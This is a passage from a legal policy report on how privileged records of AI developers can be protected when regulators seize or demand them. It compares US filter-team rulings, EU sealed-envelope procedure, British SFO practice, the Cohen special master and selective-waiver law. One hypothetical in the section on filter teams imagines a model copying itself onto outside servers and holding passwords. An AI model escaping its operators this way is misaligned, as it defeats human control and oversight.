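A developer could use this ruling if a regulator demanded the developer's records from an outside evaluator such as METR. The developer could ask a court to let it review the records that mention its lawyers, if it heard about the demand in time and had not lost the privilege by sharing those records.

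### The Baltimore firm's email

At the Baltimore law firm, the government did have the records. Fifteen agents searched the offices for six hours and copied the partner's entire email account.

| Folder | Emails seized | Emails exchanged with the client or containing the client's surname |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | About 37,000 | 62 |
| Sent items | About 15,000 | 54 |

The client therefore accounted for about 0.2 percent of the email. Many of the other messages concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same U.S. Attorney was investigating or prosecuting. The counts come from a computer specialist's statement that the firm filed, and a search by surname would miss some relevant messages. But the prosecutors gave the district court no figures of their own. Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98 percent of the email would have been unrelated.

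The Fourth Circuit found that the magistrate judge had made several mistakes. She approved the team and its rules five days before the search, at the prosecutors' request, without hearing from the firm or knowing what the agents would take. She also let the team decide which records were privileged, which is a court's job. Even paralegals and agents could classify a record as unprivileged. The rules let the team contact the firm's clients directly and ask them to waive privilege, which King considered another serious defect.

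King wrote that an opponent's review of privileged records does the privilege holder serious harm that can't be undone. Rogers made a similar point in the Rayburn opinion, but King's concerns attorney-client privilege, so it supports a company more directly. A court could still distinguish an AI developer from a law firm, because much of the harm in Baltimore fell on clients who had nothing to do with the investigation, while a developer's legal files mostly contain advice to the developer itself.

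The government complained that a judge's review would slow its investigation. King replied that prosecutors should have expected a legal challenge when they chose this method. The appeals court stopped the team on July 17, but the team had already done most of the reading. Five days later the government reported that it had "substantially reviewed" the files. In September the court assigned the review to the magistrate judge and ordered the team to hand over its work.

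The decision does not rule out every filter team. While the appeal was pending, the district court changed the rules so that nothing could go to the prosecutors without the firm's consent or a court order. In a separate opinion, Judge Rushing pointed out that the majority had not said a filter team working under these new rules took over a judicial function. She also tied the outcome to the unusual facts of the case.

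### The Optima companies' first look

A bank was suing several of the Optima companies and their owners in Delaware over much the same transactions that the FBI was investigating. The companies therefore feared that the government would learn from their records how they planned to defend themselves.

After hearing both sides, the magistrate judge replaced the original rules so that the companies would review everything first. Within 45 days of receiving the records, they had to release what was not privileged and log the rest. The filter team had to come from outside the office running the investigation and could not share a first-level supervisor with the investigators. It could read any record on the log to challenge the privilege claim, and a judge or special master would settle disputes. Investigators would receive a logged record only if the companies agreed or lost the dispute.

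The companies appealed because government lawyers could still read records the companies had logged as privileged. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against them in August 2021 and said the question was "not even close." It had found no case that barred government staff from reading such records until a court ruled on them. The new rules also avoided the faults that the Sixth and Fourth Circuits had found, because the companies reviewed the records first and the filter team could not forward one by mistake.

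The decision only weakly supports letting the government review first, because under these rules the filter team reviewed after the companies, to test their claims much as an opposing lawyer would. That avoids a problem in Jefferson's case, where the government had to argue about letters it had never seen. But a government lawyer could still read the liability memo before any judge had ruled on it. Stricter rules might let the team open a logged record only when the log entry left real doubt about the claim.

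The court also allowed the companies to appeal immediately, which could matter to a developer under investigation because the harm is complete once the government has read the records. In *Mohawk*, the Supreme Court had refused immediate appeals to ordinary litigants who lose a privilege ruling. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that those litigants can appeal after judgment, but a company that prosecutors never charge may have no later chance.

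### Courts that still accept filter teams

Most appeals courts that have considered filter teams have tolerated them. The Fifth Circuit upheld one in 2017, and the Eleventh Circuit counted seven other circuits that had approved them, or declined to criticize them, in at least some cases. Declining to criticize filter teams is weak support for them, and the Fourth Circuit is on the list because of a decision that predates the Baltimore search. In Representative Fattah's case, the Third Circuit insisted that non-lawyer agents could not decide what was privileged.

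District courts have been adding conditions to the use of filter teams. Steptoe's *DOJ taint team practice affirmed but protocols questioned* describes two rulings that accepted filter teams but did not let them send records to prosecutors before the privilege holder had reviewed them. One appears to be the Optima case before its appeal. In 2021, a federal judge in the Northern District of Georgia applied the Eleventh Circuit's decision, found the government's proposed rules insufficient and granted an injunction (*In the Matter of the Search of Information Associated with Redacted*). The government can therefore still use filter teams in most of the country, but it has a harder time defending rules like step 2 in the Baltimore protocol.

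### Hannah Natanson's devices

The FBI took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch from Natanson's home. The warrant covered only records received from the contractor or relating to him since October 2025, but the devices held her work with almost 1,200 confidential sources. The Post asked the government not to read anything until the two sides had agreed on a procedure. After a week of talks failed, the court ordered the government not to read the material.

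On February 24, Magistrate Judge William Porter refused to let a filter team search the devices and said he would search them himself. The government had acknowledged that it had probable cause for only a small fraction of what it took. It had also refused to give up the plain-view doctrine, which can let agents use evidence of other crimes they come across during a lawful search. Porter thought a filter team was especially unsuitable because the administration had been trying to find out who was talking to reporters.

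He did not return the devices to Natanson and the Post for sorting, because the devices might contain top secret information. That reason would rarely apply to an AI developer. Its safety records may be sensitive, but the company is normally entitled to have them, so a court would have less reason to keep it from reviewing them first.

The government objected that a judge who searches for evidence becomes "a member, if not the leader, of the search party." It also doubted that he could recognize classified material. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (May 4, 2026), by Judge Anthony Trenga, upheld Porter's decision. Trenga wrote that Porter had taken no part in the search of her home, and that the government could help him find the right records by proposing search terms, including confidential ones that only he would see. An AI regulator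 could also propose confidential search terms if it did not want a company to know what it suspected.

Both rulings rested mainly on protections for the press. Under the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, officers may not search for or seize material from people who plan to publish it, unless an exception applies. Congress passed the Act in response to *Zurcher*. Porter wrote that the government had seriously undermined his confidence in what it told the court by failing to mention the Act when it applied for the warrant. Trenga held that the Act barred the government from searching the protected material on Natanson's devices.

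Natanson's devices also held communications with lawyers, but Trenga noted that she and the Post did not appear to argue that these alone required a judge's review. A developer that cites the case to protect a liability memo is therefore relying on the weakest part of the case. The developer might invoke the Act for drafts of research it intends to publish, but the Act has an exception for people the government has probable cause to suspect of the crime. If agents are searching a developer's offices, the developer may well be a suspect.

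Trenga cited the Rayburn opinion for the principle that a privilege holder must have a chance to claim privilege before the executive branch sees the records. The opinion was one of several he cited, and he did not explain how far the principle extends. Still, he used the ruling in a case with no legislator.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported Natanson in court, keeps a timeline of the case. The timeline, *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), lists the government's challenge to Porter's ruling in March but no appeal from Trenga's.

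### When filter teams fail

The best-known leak happened in the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama. Boggs, citing a 1991 decision, recounted that a filter team gave investigators tapes of lawyer-client conversations. In a later Maryland case against a defendant named Elbaz, a filter team gave prosecutors thousands of potentially privileged documents, and the prosecutors examined some of them. A judge described those errors in an opinion one week after the magistrate judge in the same district had approved the Baltimore team.

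In the Harbor Healthcare case, the filter team had already passed privileged material to the prosecutors when the company asked for it back. The Fifth Circuit decided that the government should return the material, reasoning that a filter team has no practical effect if the government keeps copies, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) explains. In August 2021, a federal judge declared a mistrial in Los Angeles prosecutors' case against the lawyer Michael Avenatti. The law firm BCLP attributes the mistrial to an apparent mistake by the filter team.

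These remedies put very different amounts of pressure on the government. Prosecutors lose little by returning a document they have already read, but a mistrial can waste months of their work. A regulator that sues an AI developer for civil penalties has no criminal trial at risk, so if its filter team leaks the liability memo, a court would need another remedy, such as removing from the case everyone who read the memo.

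Nobody can calculate an error rate from a handful of court cases. Courts rarely write opinions about filter teams that work well, so the cases make filter teams look worse than they are. But when a team sends a privileged record straight to investigators, the holder may never find out. Rules that give the holder copies and a chance to object would prevent some leaks and reveal others.

### When a filter team makes sense for AI safety records

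The case for a filter team is strongest when the government has already seized the records and delay could get people hurt. Suppose a model has copied itself onto outside servers, and agents with a warrant have copied the developer's systems before the logs could disappear. Engineers need to know which servers the model reached and which passwords it has, so the 45 days the Optima companies had for their review would be far too long.

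Even then, the government needs to read only some of the records first. The filter team could begin with agent transcripts and system logs, which rarely contain legal advice, and pass them on within hours. It could leave email and the legal department's folders unopened for the company to review. If the logs did not show how the model got out, a filter lawyer might have to read the security firm's report and give the engineers only the facts they needed to stop the model. The prosecutors could wait for a ruling on the report.

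This approach has some precedent. Soon after the Sixth Circuit's decision in 2006, another federal court approved a filter team for an investigation of detainee suicides, according to WilmerHale's *Privilege Standing Committee Update*. The investigation aimed in part to prevent further disruptions at the prison. The court relied partly on judges' deference to prison officials, which an AI regulator might not get, but the regulator would have a similar need to prevent further harm.

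A filter team is also reasonable for records that an employee has sent to a regulator, because the regulator already has them. But a regulator that has only issued a subpoena has no comparable reason to review the records first, because the developer still holds them and a court can set deadlines for the developer's review. The same is true of most audits and planned evaluations.

A filter team may not save time if the company goes to court over it. The Fourth Circuit replaced the Baltimore team 86 days after the search. It took 110 days to settle who would search Natanson's devices, and 391 days for the Eleventh Circuit to uphold the Optima rules. A government agency that wants quick access should therefore propose rules that a company has little reason to challenge:

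- **Staff:** The team comes from another office and shares no first-level supervisor with the investigators. A small regulator, such as New York's AI office, may have to borrow people from another agency.
- **Search terms:** The company supplies the names of its lawyers, their firms and any consultants they hired. The team sets aside matching records unread, except for facts it needs urgently.
- **Decisions:** Engineers can identify the useful technical records, but only lawyers decide whether something may be privileged.
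- **Copies:** The company gets a copy of each record quickly. In the Optima case, the government had 48 hours after processing a record to provide one.
- **Release:** Apart from technical logs in an emergency, investigators receive nothing until the company agrees or a judge rules.
- **Other uses:** The government promises not to use evidence of unrelated wrongdoing that the team happens to see.
- **Team log:** The team records who opened each file, when, and what they decided, so that a judge can trace a leak.
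- **Hearing:** A judge hears the company soon after the seizure, when both sides know what the government took, and can change the rules.

The promise about other uses may be the hardest to get. The government refused to make it in the Natanson case, and in the Baltimore case King doubted that instructions to the team would be enough. He wrote that agents may find it difficult to keep evidence of a possible crime from their superiors. A filter lawyer at a state attorney general's office could face the same difficulty if a developer's email about one incident revealed that the company had hidden another. It would be safer if the team never opened that email, which is another reason to start with the technical logs.

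## Letting the company claim first and a neutral reviewer decide

A filter team keeps privileged records from investigators, but other government staff still read them. European competition law is stricter, because officials may not read a record that a company claims is privileged until the company has had time to go to court. The European Commission must follow this rule in competition cases and also enforces the AI Act, so AI developers may well ask for the same treatment. In Britain and the United States, an independent barrister or a special master sometimes reviews the claims instead.

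### The origin of the European procedure

In July 1979 the Commission ordered AM & S Europe, a mining and smelting company based in Britain, to produce all the documents it had claimed as privileged. Inspectors would read each one in full and decide whether the claim was valid. The company agreed that the Commission could judge its claims, but only from a description of the documents. If the description did not satisfy the Commission, an independent third party could check it.

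In *AM & S Europe Limited v Commission of the European Communities* (1982), the European Court of Justice held that EU law protects written communications between a client and an independent lawyer if they serve the client's rights of defence, meaning its ability to answer accusations. A company claiming this protection must give the Commission enough evidence to support the claim, but it does not have to reveal what the communications say.

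However, the Court refused to let an arbitrator settle disputes, although the British government and Europe's bar associations had both proposed some kind of outside expert. The Commission makes the first decision, even though it is the investigator the claim is made against. Only the EU courts can overrule it, so a neutral reviewer becomes involved only if the company sues.

Most of the disputed advice dated from 1972 and 1973, when Britain was joining the European Community and the company wanted to avoid conflict with the competition authorities. The Court protected it even though the investigation came years later. By the same reasoning, an outside lawyer's advice on complying with the AI Act might be protected even if the developer received it long before any incident.

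### The sealed envelope

Trans-Lex's *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd and Akcros Chemicals Ltd v. Commission*, the text of a 2007 judgment by what is now the EU's General Court, explains how the procedure works during an inspection:

1. The company says which record it considers privileged and why. It can name the author and the recipient, describe their jobs, and explain the record's purpose and where it was filed.
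2. Officials may glance at the heading and layout to check the claim. The company can refuse even that if a glance would reveal the contents, but it has to explain why.
3. If officials still doubt the claim, they can put a copy in a sealed envelope and take it away.
4. The Commission decides on the claim without opening the envelope. If it rejects the claim, it must issue a formal decision that the company can challenge in court.
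5. The Commission waits for the deadline for a challenge to pass before it reads the record. WilmerHale's *EU Court Clarifies Limits on Legal Privilege in European Commission Investigations* gives that deadline as two months.
6. A company that sues must also ask the court to suspend the decision, because the lawsuit alone does not keep the envelope closed.

A developer could say that a partner at an outside law firm wrote the liability memo to the general counsel, in reply to a request for advice on possible lawsuits. A good privilege log entry contains about that much detail. A glance at the letterhead would probably do no harm, but seeing the first page might if the memo opens with its conclusion.

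The judgment arose from an inspection in February 2003 at the offices of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros in Eccles, Manchester. The companies' representatives asked the officials to use sealed envelopes. The officials insisted on looking briefly at the file and warned that refusing could count as obstruction, which carried criminal penalties. The lead inspector then went through the file beside a company representative.

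Five documents remained in dispute. The officials sealed two copies of a manager's memo in an envelope. They put his handwritten notes and two emails with an in-house lawyer straight into the investigation file, because the team leader was sure they were not privileged.

The General Court held that the Commission had broken the rules twice, by forcing the companies to let it look at the memo and the notes, and by reading the notes and emails before the companies could go to court. The judges wrote that reading a confidential document "is in itself a breach of this principle," even if the Commission never uses it as evidence. Like Justice Marshall in *Weatherford*, they worried that nobody could trace how officials had used what they read. On appeal, the European Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals & Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010) that the breach occurs when an official seizes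 a privileged document, not when the Commission relies on it.

EU law therefore reaches much the same conclusion as the Rayburn ruling, but for ordinary companies with no constitutional role. A developer arguing that it should be able to claim privilege before disclosing records would do better to cite *Akzo* than the Rayburn ruling, which concerned a congressman.

The companies still lost, because the General Court decided that none of the five documents was privileged. Their only gain from the Commission's mistakes was that the Commission had to bear two-fifths of the legal costs. This is a weak deterrent, because an official who guesses correctly that a document is unprivileged risks little by reading it too early.

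### When the Commission opened the envelope

The Commission opened the envelope and read the memo three years before the General Court decided whether the memo was privileged. It had rejected the companies' claims in May 2003, and that October a judge suspended the part of the decision that would have let it open the envelope. In September 2004 the president of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension. According to Lexploria's summary of the order, the case was not urgent enough to justify a suspension, since a later ruling against the Commission would oblige it to undo the effects of opening the envelope.

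The 2004 order is hard to reconcile with the 2007 judgment, which held that banning the use of a document does not repair the harm from reading it. If that is right, a company with a plausible claim should usually get a suspension. But the order came from the higher court, so a developer cannot be confident of getting a suspension. The procedure guarantees the developer a chance to go to a judge before the Commission reads the record, but the Commission may still read it before the judge has ruled on whether it is privileged.

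The bar associations also disliked the Commission keeping the envelope in its own offices, and suggested leaving it with the court or a neutral third party. This is easier with electronic records, because the Commission could hold an encrypted copy while the court or an outside lawyer kept the key. An evaluator who came across legal advice during remote access could have the file locked the same way, but she would already have read part of it.

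### Records written to prepare for legal advice

The memo in the envelope is a useful warning for engineers. The general manager of Akcros talked to employees about possible breaches of competition law and wrote up what he learned for his superior. Six days later, he discussed the memo with an outside lawyer by telephone. The companies had the lawyer's time sheet as proof of the call, and one copy of the memo had the lawyer's name written on it.

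The General Court accepted that a document can be privileged even if nobody sends it to a lawyer, but only if the company prepared it exclusively to seek legal advice. In his memo, the manager asked his superior to approve two recommendations and did not mention legal advice. A later discussion with a lawyer did not make the memo privileged, and neither did the fact that outside lawyers coordinated the compliance program under which he had gathered the information.

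This test is stricter than both American tests for records with two purposes. The security firm's report on an AI incident would probably fail it, so the Commission may be able to demand the report even if the developer has carefully built a case for work-product protection in the United States.

### Whose advice counts

EU privilege also depends on who the lawyer is, and in Commission investigations it covers only outside lawyers. The two emails in the Akzo case were between the general manager and an in-house lawyer. He belonged to the Dutch bar, which could discipline him, and his contract required the company to respect his independence. The Court of Justice nevertheless dismissed the companies' appeal in 2010 because he was in-house.

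To get around the problem, the General Court had suggested that outside lawyers do the sensitive work together with the legal department, since communications between the two groups can be privileged. Goodwin (2025) objects that large companies can afford this but smaller ones often cannot. The biggest AI developers can afford it, but in the first hours after an incident, the only lawyer awake and informed may be an employee, so the earliest and frankest advice may be the least protected.

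Advice from American law firms may be unprotected too. In *AM & S*, the Court of Justice limited the privilege to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. The privilege now also covers lawyers entitled to practise in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, the other countries in the European Economic Area (EEA). A California developer's outside counsel will usually not qualify. According to Paul, Weiss' *A Judicial Reminder That U.S. In-house Legal Advice Is Disclosable* (2026), British lawyers have faced the same doubt since Brexit, and nobody has yet tested the requirement in court.

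The chipmaker Broadcom came close to testing it in 2026. In February the European Commission demanded documents about how Broadcom licenses the software of VMware, a company it had bought. Some of the documents were privileged in the United States, and Broadcom objected. The Commission then agreed to exempt legal advice from outside lawyers, wherever they had qualified, but still wanted the communications with in-house lawyers. On August 3 the General Court refused to suspend the demand, as Macfarlanes' *Broadcom/VMware* explains. The court reasoned that EU privilege would not be uniform if other countries' laws decided what it covered. It also allowed the Commission to demand documents stored abroad.

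American developers can ask for a similar exemption, but they have no right to one. The Commission granted this one out of respect for other countries' laws, and only for that stage of the investigation. It still maintains that communications with outside lawyers from non-EU countries are not privileged. Macfarlanes notes that the court considered the exemption when it found that the demand respected Broadcom's rights of defence, so a demand without one might be easier to challenge. Broadcom's main case is still pending. *ACC applies to intervene in European General Court* (So, 2026) reports that the Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, applied to join the case on August 13.

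Reform seems unlikely to help soon. In a November 2025 policy brief, Commission competition officials found no compelling reason to protect in-house advice and warned that protecting it might delay investigations, as HSF Kramer (2025) reports. National laws have been moving the other way. France has extended privilege to in-house lawyers, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2026), and the association says that the number of EU countries with such a privilege has more than doubled in 15 years. But a French privilege does not bind the Commission, because the EU courts apply their own definition.

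The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran points out that nobody has confirmed that any of these rules apply under the AI Act. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* considers it likely that they do, because the privilege rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and not only on competition law. A developer should therefore have EEA-qualified outside lawyers give any advice it would want to withhold from the Commission, and should ask for the Broadcom exemption at the start.

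### Seizing first and sorting later in Britain

British investigators often take a whole computer because they cannot separate the privileged files during a search. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 allows this when sorting on the spot is not reasonably practicable. The investigators must give the occupier written notice of what they took. They must examine the material as soon as they reasonably can, and only as far as necessary to work out what they may keep. They must also consider letting the owner or a representative attend the examination. They must return any privileged items that they can practicably separate from material they are entitled to keep.

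The owner can ask a judge to order the return of privileged material. Once the owner applies, investigators generally may not examine the disputed material until the judge rules or the owner agrees. A British privilege holder therefore gets this protection automatically, whereas Akzo had to request it from a court and eventually lost it.

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, uses independent barristers to decide which seized files are privileged. Somebody first has to find the files that may be privileged, and the SFO gave this job to its own technical staff, who ran search terms across the seized data.

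In *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016), the High Court held that the SFO's own technical staff could search a man's devices if they had no part in the investigation. He had argued that people outside the agency should do the searching as well as the review. The court required a system that could reasonably be expected to keep investigators from reading privileged material before an independent lawyer had reviewed it.

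The ruling sensibly distinguishes between handling files and reading them, since a technician who searches for a law firm's name learns very little about the firm's advice. This approach would suit a small AI regulator, which could have its own computer staff run the search and hire outside lawyers only for the files it set aside. The weakness, as with filter teams, is that search terms miss some privileged files, which then go to the investigators unless the company has a chance to object.

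### The special master in the Cohen case

On April 9, 2018, FBI agents searched the home, office and hotel room of Michael Cohen, President Trump's personal lawyer. Prosecutors wanted a filter team to review the seized materials. Cohen wanted his own lawyers to review them first, and Trump's lawyers asked for the same right. On April 27, Judge Kimba Wood appointed Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge, as special master.

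Lawyers for Cohen, Trump and the Trump Organization received copies of the files and marked those they considered privileged. Jones reviewed their claims, and anyone who disagreed with her could take an objection to Judge Wood. Prosecutors received the unclaimed files in batches while the review continued. This process was much closer to the remand order in the Rayburn case than to a filter team, except that a special master did the reading instead of the judge.

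The agents had seized several million files. By early June, Jones had reported on about 290,000 items and found roughly 160 of them privileged, fewer than one in a thousand. The share for the whole review was also well under 1 percent. The share may be higher in an AI developer's legal department, because Cohen had very few legal clients and much of his work was business. The review still suggests that even a lawyer's files can consist mostly of material that investigators are entitled to read.

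The review ended in August, about four months after the search. The government paid half of Jones's fees, and Cohen, Trump and the Trump Organization shared the other half. Splitting the bill gives both sides a reason to limit disputes, though a wealthy privilege holder may not care much about the cost.

Judge Wood also discouraged weak claims by requiring objections to Jones's decisions to be public, except for anything that would reveal a file's contents. A company may be willing to tell a special master privately that a test report is legal advice, but it will be less willing to say so in a court filing that journalists and customers can read.

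Podgor and Metcalf argue in *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* that courts should give this kind of review to a neutral party whenever the government takes privileged material from lawyers. They complain that the method varies from case to case and that the government largely controls the choice, though they acknowledge that a greater role for judges has drawbacks. Their proposal concerns lawyers' files, so, like the Baltimore ruling, it helps an AI developer less than it helps a law firm. Courts can also decide that a special master is unwarranted. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the appointment of one to review documents seized from Trump's home at Mar-a-Lago.

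### How each system deals with delay

| | EU competition cases | SFO | Cohen review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the records first | The company, though officials may glance at a record if it allows them to | SFO technical staff run searches, then an independent barrister reads the results | Lawyers for the privilege holders |
| Who decides disputes | The Commission, then the EU courts | The barrister, or a judge if the owner applies | The special master, then the judge |
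| Deadline | Two months to challenge the Commission's decision | As soon as reasonably practicable | Dates set by the judge |
| Who pays | The court divides the costs of a lawsuit | The SFO hires the barrister | The government paid half, the privilege holders the rest |
| Penalty for bad claims | Fines, or a larger fine at the end of the case | No specific fine | Public objections, and a filter team for files not reviewed in time |

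The usual objection to letting the company claim first is that it will claim too much and take too long. The Commission raised it in 1979, warning that arbitration might defeat its investigations altogether. The Court of Justice answered in *AM & S* that a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the Commission's order. When the Commission repeated the objection in the Akzo case, the General Court added that the Commission could fine a company for making clearly unfounded claims or for refusing a brief look without a good reason, and could treat such conduct as an aggravating circumstance when setting a final fine. Aggravating circumstances generally add 10 to 30 percent, according to Orrick.

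Those answers are only partly convincing. The Akzo dispute took more than four and a half years to reach its first judgment and another three to finish. But it concerned only five documents, and the rest of the investigation went ahead. The Commission fined the companies in November 2009, ten months before the final ruling, without relying on the two emails still in dispute. As in *Sports Direct*, the delay in court did less harm because the investigator already had everything else.

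The damage is greater when a court suspends a whole request. In September 2023 the Commission demanded messages from the French media companies Vivendi and Lagardère, which challenged the demands on privacy grounds. The courts suspended the requests until the main cases ended (Clifford Chance, 2026). The companies lost in June 2026, after the Commission had waited more than two and a half years. In the Broadcom case, the General Court refused a suspension partly because granting one risked encouraging such tactics.

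Britain reduces delay by not waiting for the owner to review everything. The SFO's staff can start searching as soon as they have the search terms, and the investigators can begin with the files that do not match them. The owner can still apply to a judge to stop privileged material from being examined, and the 2001 Act sets no fixed date for a ruling.

Judge Wood's method was more forceful. By the end of May 2018, Cohen's lawyers had reviewed about 1.3 million of 3.7 million files. She gave them until mid-June to finish and said that a government filter team would review whatever remained. They had wanted above all to avoid a filter team, so they had a strong reason to hurry. The government did not have to prove bad faith or ask for a fine, because the lawyers would lose the right to review the files first if they missed the deadline.

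For an AI incident, that is probably the best of the three answers, because it moves the review forward without anyone having to decide whether the company is stalling. The deadlines would have to be much shorter, and the regulator would need the logs and transcripts before the privilege review began. Some of the time spent in the Cohen case was also avoidable, since the court didn't appoint Jones until 18 days after the search. A developer and a regulator could agree on a reviewer in advance, check her for conflicts of interest and arrange her access to secure systems, so she could start on the day of the request.

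## Keeping a record privileged after a regulator has seen it

A neutral reviewer can keep the liability memo away from a regulator, but sometimes the developer wants the regulator to read it. The memo may show that managers took an incident seriously, and a prosecutor may go easier on a company that shares it. But in most US courts, a developer that voluntarily shares the memo loses the privilege against everyone else, including shareholders and the people its model harmed, and a good order of review doesn't prevent this.

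Selective waiver would let the developer show a record to a regulator and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Only one federal appeals court has adopted it for attorney-client privilege.

### Diversified, Qwest and Pacific Pictures

The Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota and Missouri, accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had answered a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by handing over a memo and a report by its lawyers. An opponent in a civil case then sought the same documents. The court held that the company had waived the privilege only for the SEC. The court explained this in one paragraph, mainly arguing that a full waiver might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

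In the Tenth Circuit's *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006), Judge Murphy reviewed other courts' decisions and found almost no support for that view. Qwest, a telecommunications company, had given the SEC and the Justice Department more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents while they were investigating it, and had withheld another 390,000. Investors who were already suing Qwest over many of the same issues asked for the 220,000 pages. The court refused to block an order giving them the pages, though Qwest could black out its lawyers' opinions. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision that November (McGrath and Cross, 2006, *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"*).

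The Ninth Circuit rejected selective waiver in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff was a lawyer and business adviser to the heirs of Superman's creators, and one of his employees sent documents to D.C. Comics (Willamette Law Online, *In re Pacific Pictures*, 2012). Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the employee and gave them the documents under a grand jury subpoena. D.C. Comics then demanded the documents in its own lawsuit. The court held that giving the documents to the prosecutors had ended the privilege against D.C. Comics as well as the government (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials*, 2012).

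Toberoff had requested the subpoena himself, so it did not make his disclosure involuntary. Shimada, Bowen and Wang (2012) warn in *Ninth Circuit rejects 'selective waiver' of attorney-client privilege* that answering a subpoena is not necessarily involuntary, and only involuntary production preserves the privilege. A developer that could have listed the memo on a privilege log but handed it over has probably waived the privilege. If it objects, loses in court and then obeys the judge's order, it has a good argument that it waived nothing, so claiming privilege before disclosure also helps it in later lawsuits. The same precaution makes sense when the European Commission demands an in-house lawyer's memo that EU law does not protect, because an American plaintiff may later argue that the company handed it over voluntarily.

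Privilege is at greater risk when a developer gives access by agreement. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave privileged records to a Defense Department audit agency and later argued that it had no choice. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that MIT had accepted any duty to disclose when it became a defense contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A developer that signs a testing agreement with a government evaluator, and then lets the evaluator read legal advice, would face the argument that it also accepted any such duty by signing.

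### Whether plaintiffs are any worse off

Judge Boggs, who later wrote the Sixth Circuit's ruling against a filter team, made the best case for selective waiver in a 2002 dissent. He argued that if showing documents to the government means losing privilege, a company will usually show them to nobody. Selective waiver, he reasoned, would let the government learn something and leave private plaintiffs no worse off, since they usually wouldn't get the documents either way. Even the Third Circuit, which rejected selective waiver, accepted that it would not hurt plaintiffs.

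Courts that reject selective waiver answer that attorney-client privilege exists to encourage candor with lawyers, and that cooperating with an agency is unrelated to that purpose. The D.C. Circuit added that a client cannot "pick and choose among his opponents." The Tenth Circuit also thought selective waiver could make employees less candid. If a developer can give its lawyers' interview notes to a regulator and still keep them privileged in later lawsuits, an engineer has more reason to be guarded with those lawyers.

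The case for selective waiver depends largely on whether companies would stop cooperating without it, and the evidence is thin. The court pointed out that Qwest had handed over its documents even though lawsuits were pending and almost every appeals court was against selective waiver. The Justice Department, which supposedly needed the rule, took no position and declined to take part in the oral argument. But the court cases involve only companies that cooperated, because a company that keeps its memo from the government never has to litigate selective waiver. Qwest also withheld more pages than it released, and it might have released some of the withheld pages under a different rule.

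Business groups argued that companies have little choice, because prosecutors treat a refusal to share privileged records as a failure to cooperate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006) summarizes the group's request that courts imply a limited waiver so that private lawsuits do not add to a company's troubles. Judge Murphy accepted that companies probably feel some pressure, but he found nothing in the record about how Qwest had been treated. He left the matter to Congress and the committees that write court rules.

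### What a confidentiality agreement adds

Qwest had signed confidentiality agreements with both agencies, but the agreements let the agencies disclose the documents whenever that would further their duties. The Justice Department used some as evidence in a criminal trial, gave others to defendants in three criminal cases, and kept no record of where they went. Qwest admitted that the most widely circulated pages had lost their protection, and a judge would have had to trace all 220,000 pages to identify them.

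A stricter confidentiality agreement might preserve protection in some courts. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, declined in 1993 to rule that every voluntary disclosure to the government waives work-product protection, and mentioned confidentiality agreements as a possible exception. The Tenth Circuit said its decision did not cover an agreement that bars any further disclosure without the privilege holder's consent. The Third and Sixth Circuits have held that an agreement does not prevent waiver. A California appeals court has held the same, so a developer based in San Francisco should not rely on one.

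Lawyers' opinions are somewhat more likely to stay protected than the rest of a file. The Fourth Circuit held in 1988 that a company that had disclosed work product to the government kept protection for its lawyers' opinions but not for the other material. Under that approach, a plaintiff could get the security firm's findings about a failed safeguard but not the lawyers' assessment of their client's chances in court.

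### The limits of Rule 502

Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in 2008. The federal courts' policy body had told Congress that the costs of privilege review were "skyrocketing," according to Moore & Van Allen's *Protecting the Attorney-Client Privilege*. An early draft of the rule included selective waiver, but the final version omits it.

The rule helps a developer in three situations:

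- **Mistakes:** If the developer accidentally gives a federal agency a privileged record, it keeps the privilege, provided it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterwards.
- **Related records:** If it deliberately gives a federal agency one memo, it usually does not lose the privilege in other memos on the subject. It can lose them if fairness requires a court to consider them together.
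- **Court orders:** A federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with a case before the court waives nothing, and that order binds every other federal and state court.

Only a court order could protect a memo that the developer shows to a regulator on purpose, and some judges have doubted that such orders can cover deliberate disclosures. A judge also cannot issue one unless there is a case, and most safety inquiries begin long before anyone sues. An agreement between the developer and the regulator binds only the two of them, so a plaintiff can still argue that the developer waived privilege.

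The protections for mistakes and related records apply to disclosures to federal agencies or in court proceedings. They do not cover a memo that a developer emails to California's Office of Emergency Services with an incident report. State law would decide whether that memo stays privileged.

### Statutes that preserve privilege

Congress has passed laws that protect disclosures in particular fields. Some of these laws preserve an existing privilege, and others also create a new protection for the report itself.

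| Law | What it protects | Against whom | What plaintiffs can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)) | Existing privilege in anything a bank gives its regulators | Everyone except the regulator that receives it | All unprivileged records |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Existing privilege in technical threat data shared with the federal government | Anyone who argues that sharing waived it | The company's own unprivileged data |
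| Critical-infrastructure reporting law (2022) | Existing privilege, the report, and records made only to prepare it | Private plaintiffs, regulators and other authorities | Logs, emails and other records made for any other purpose |
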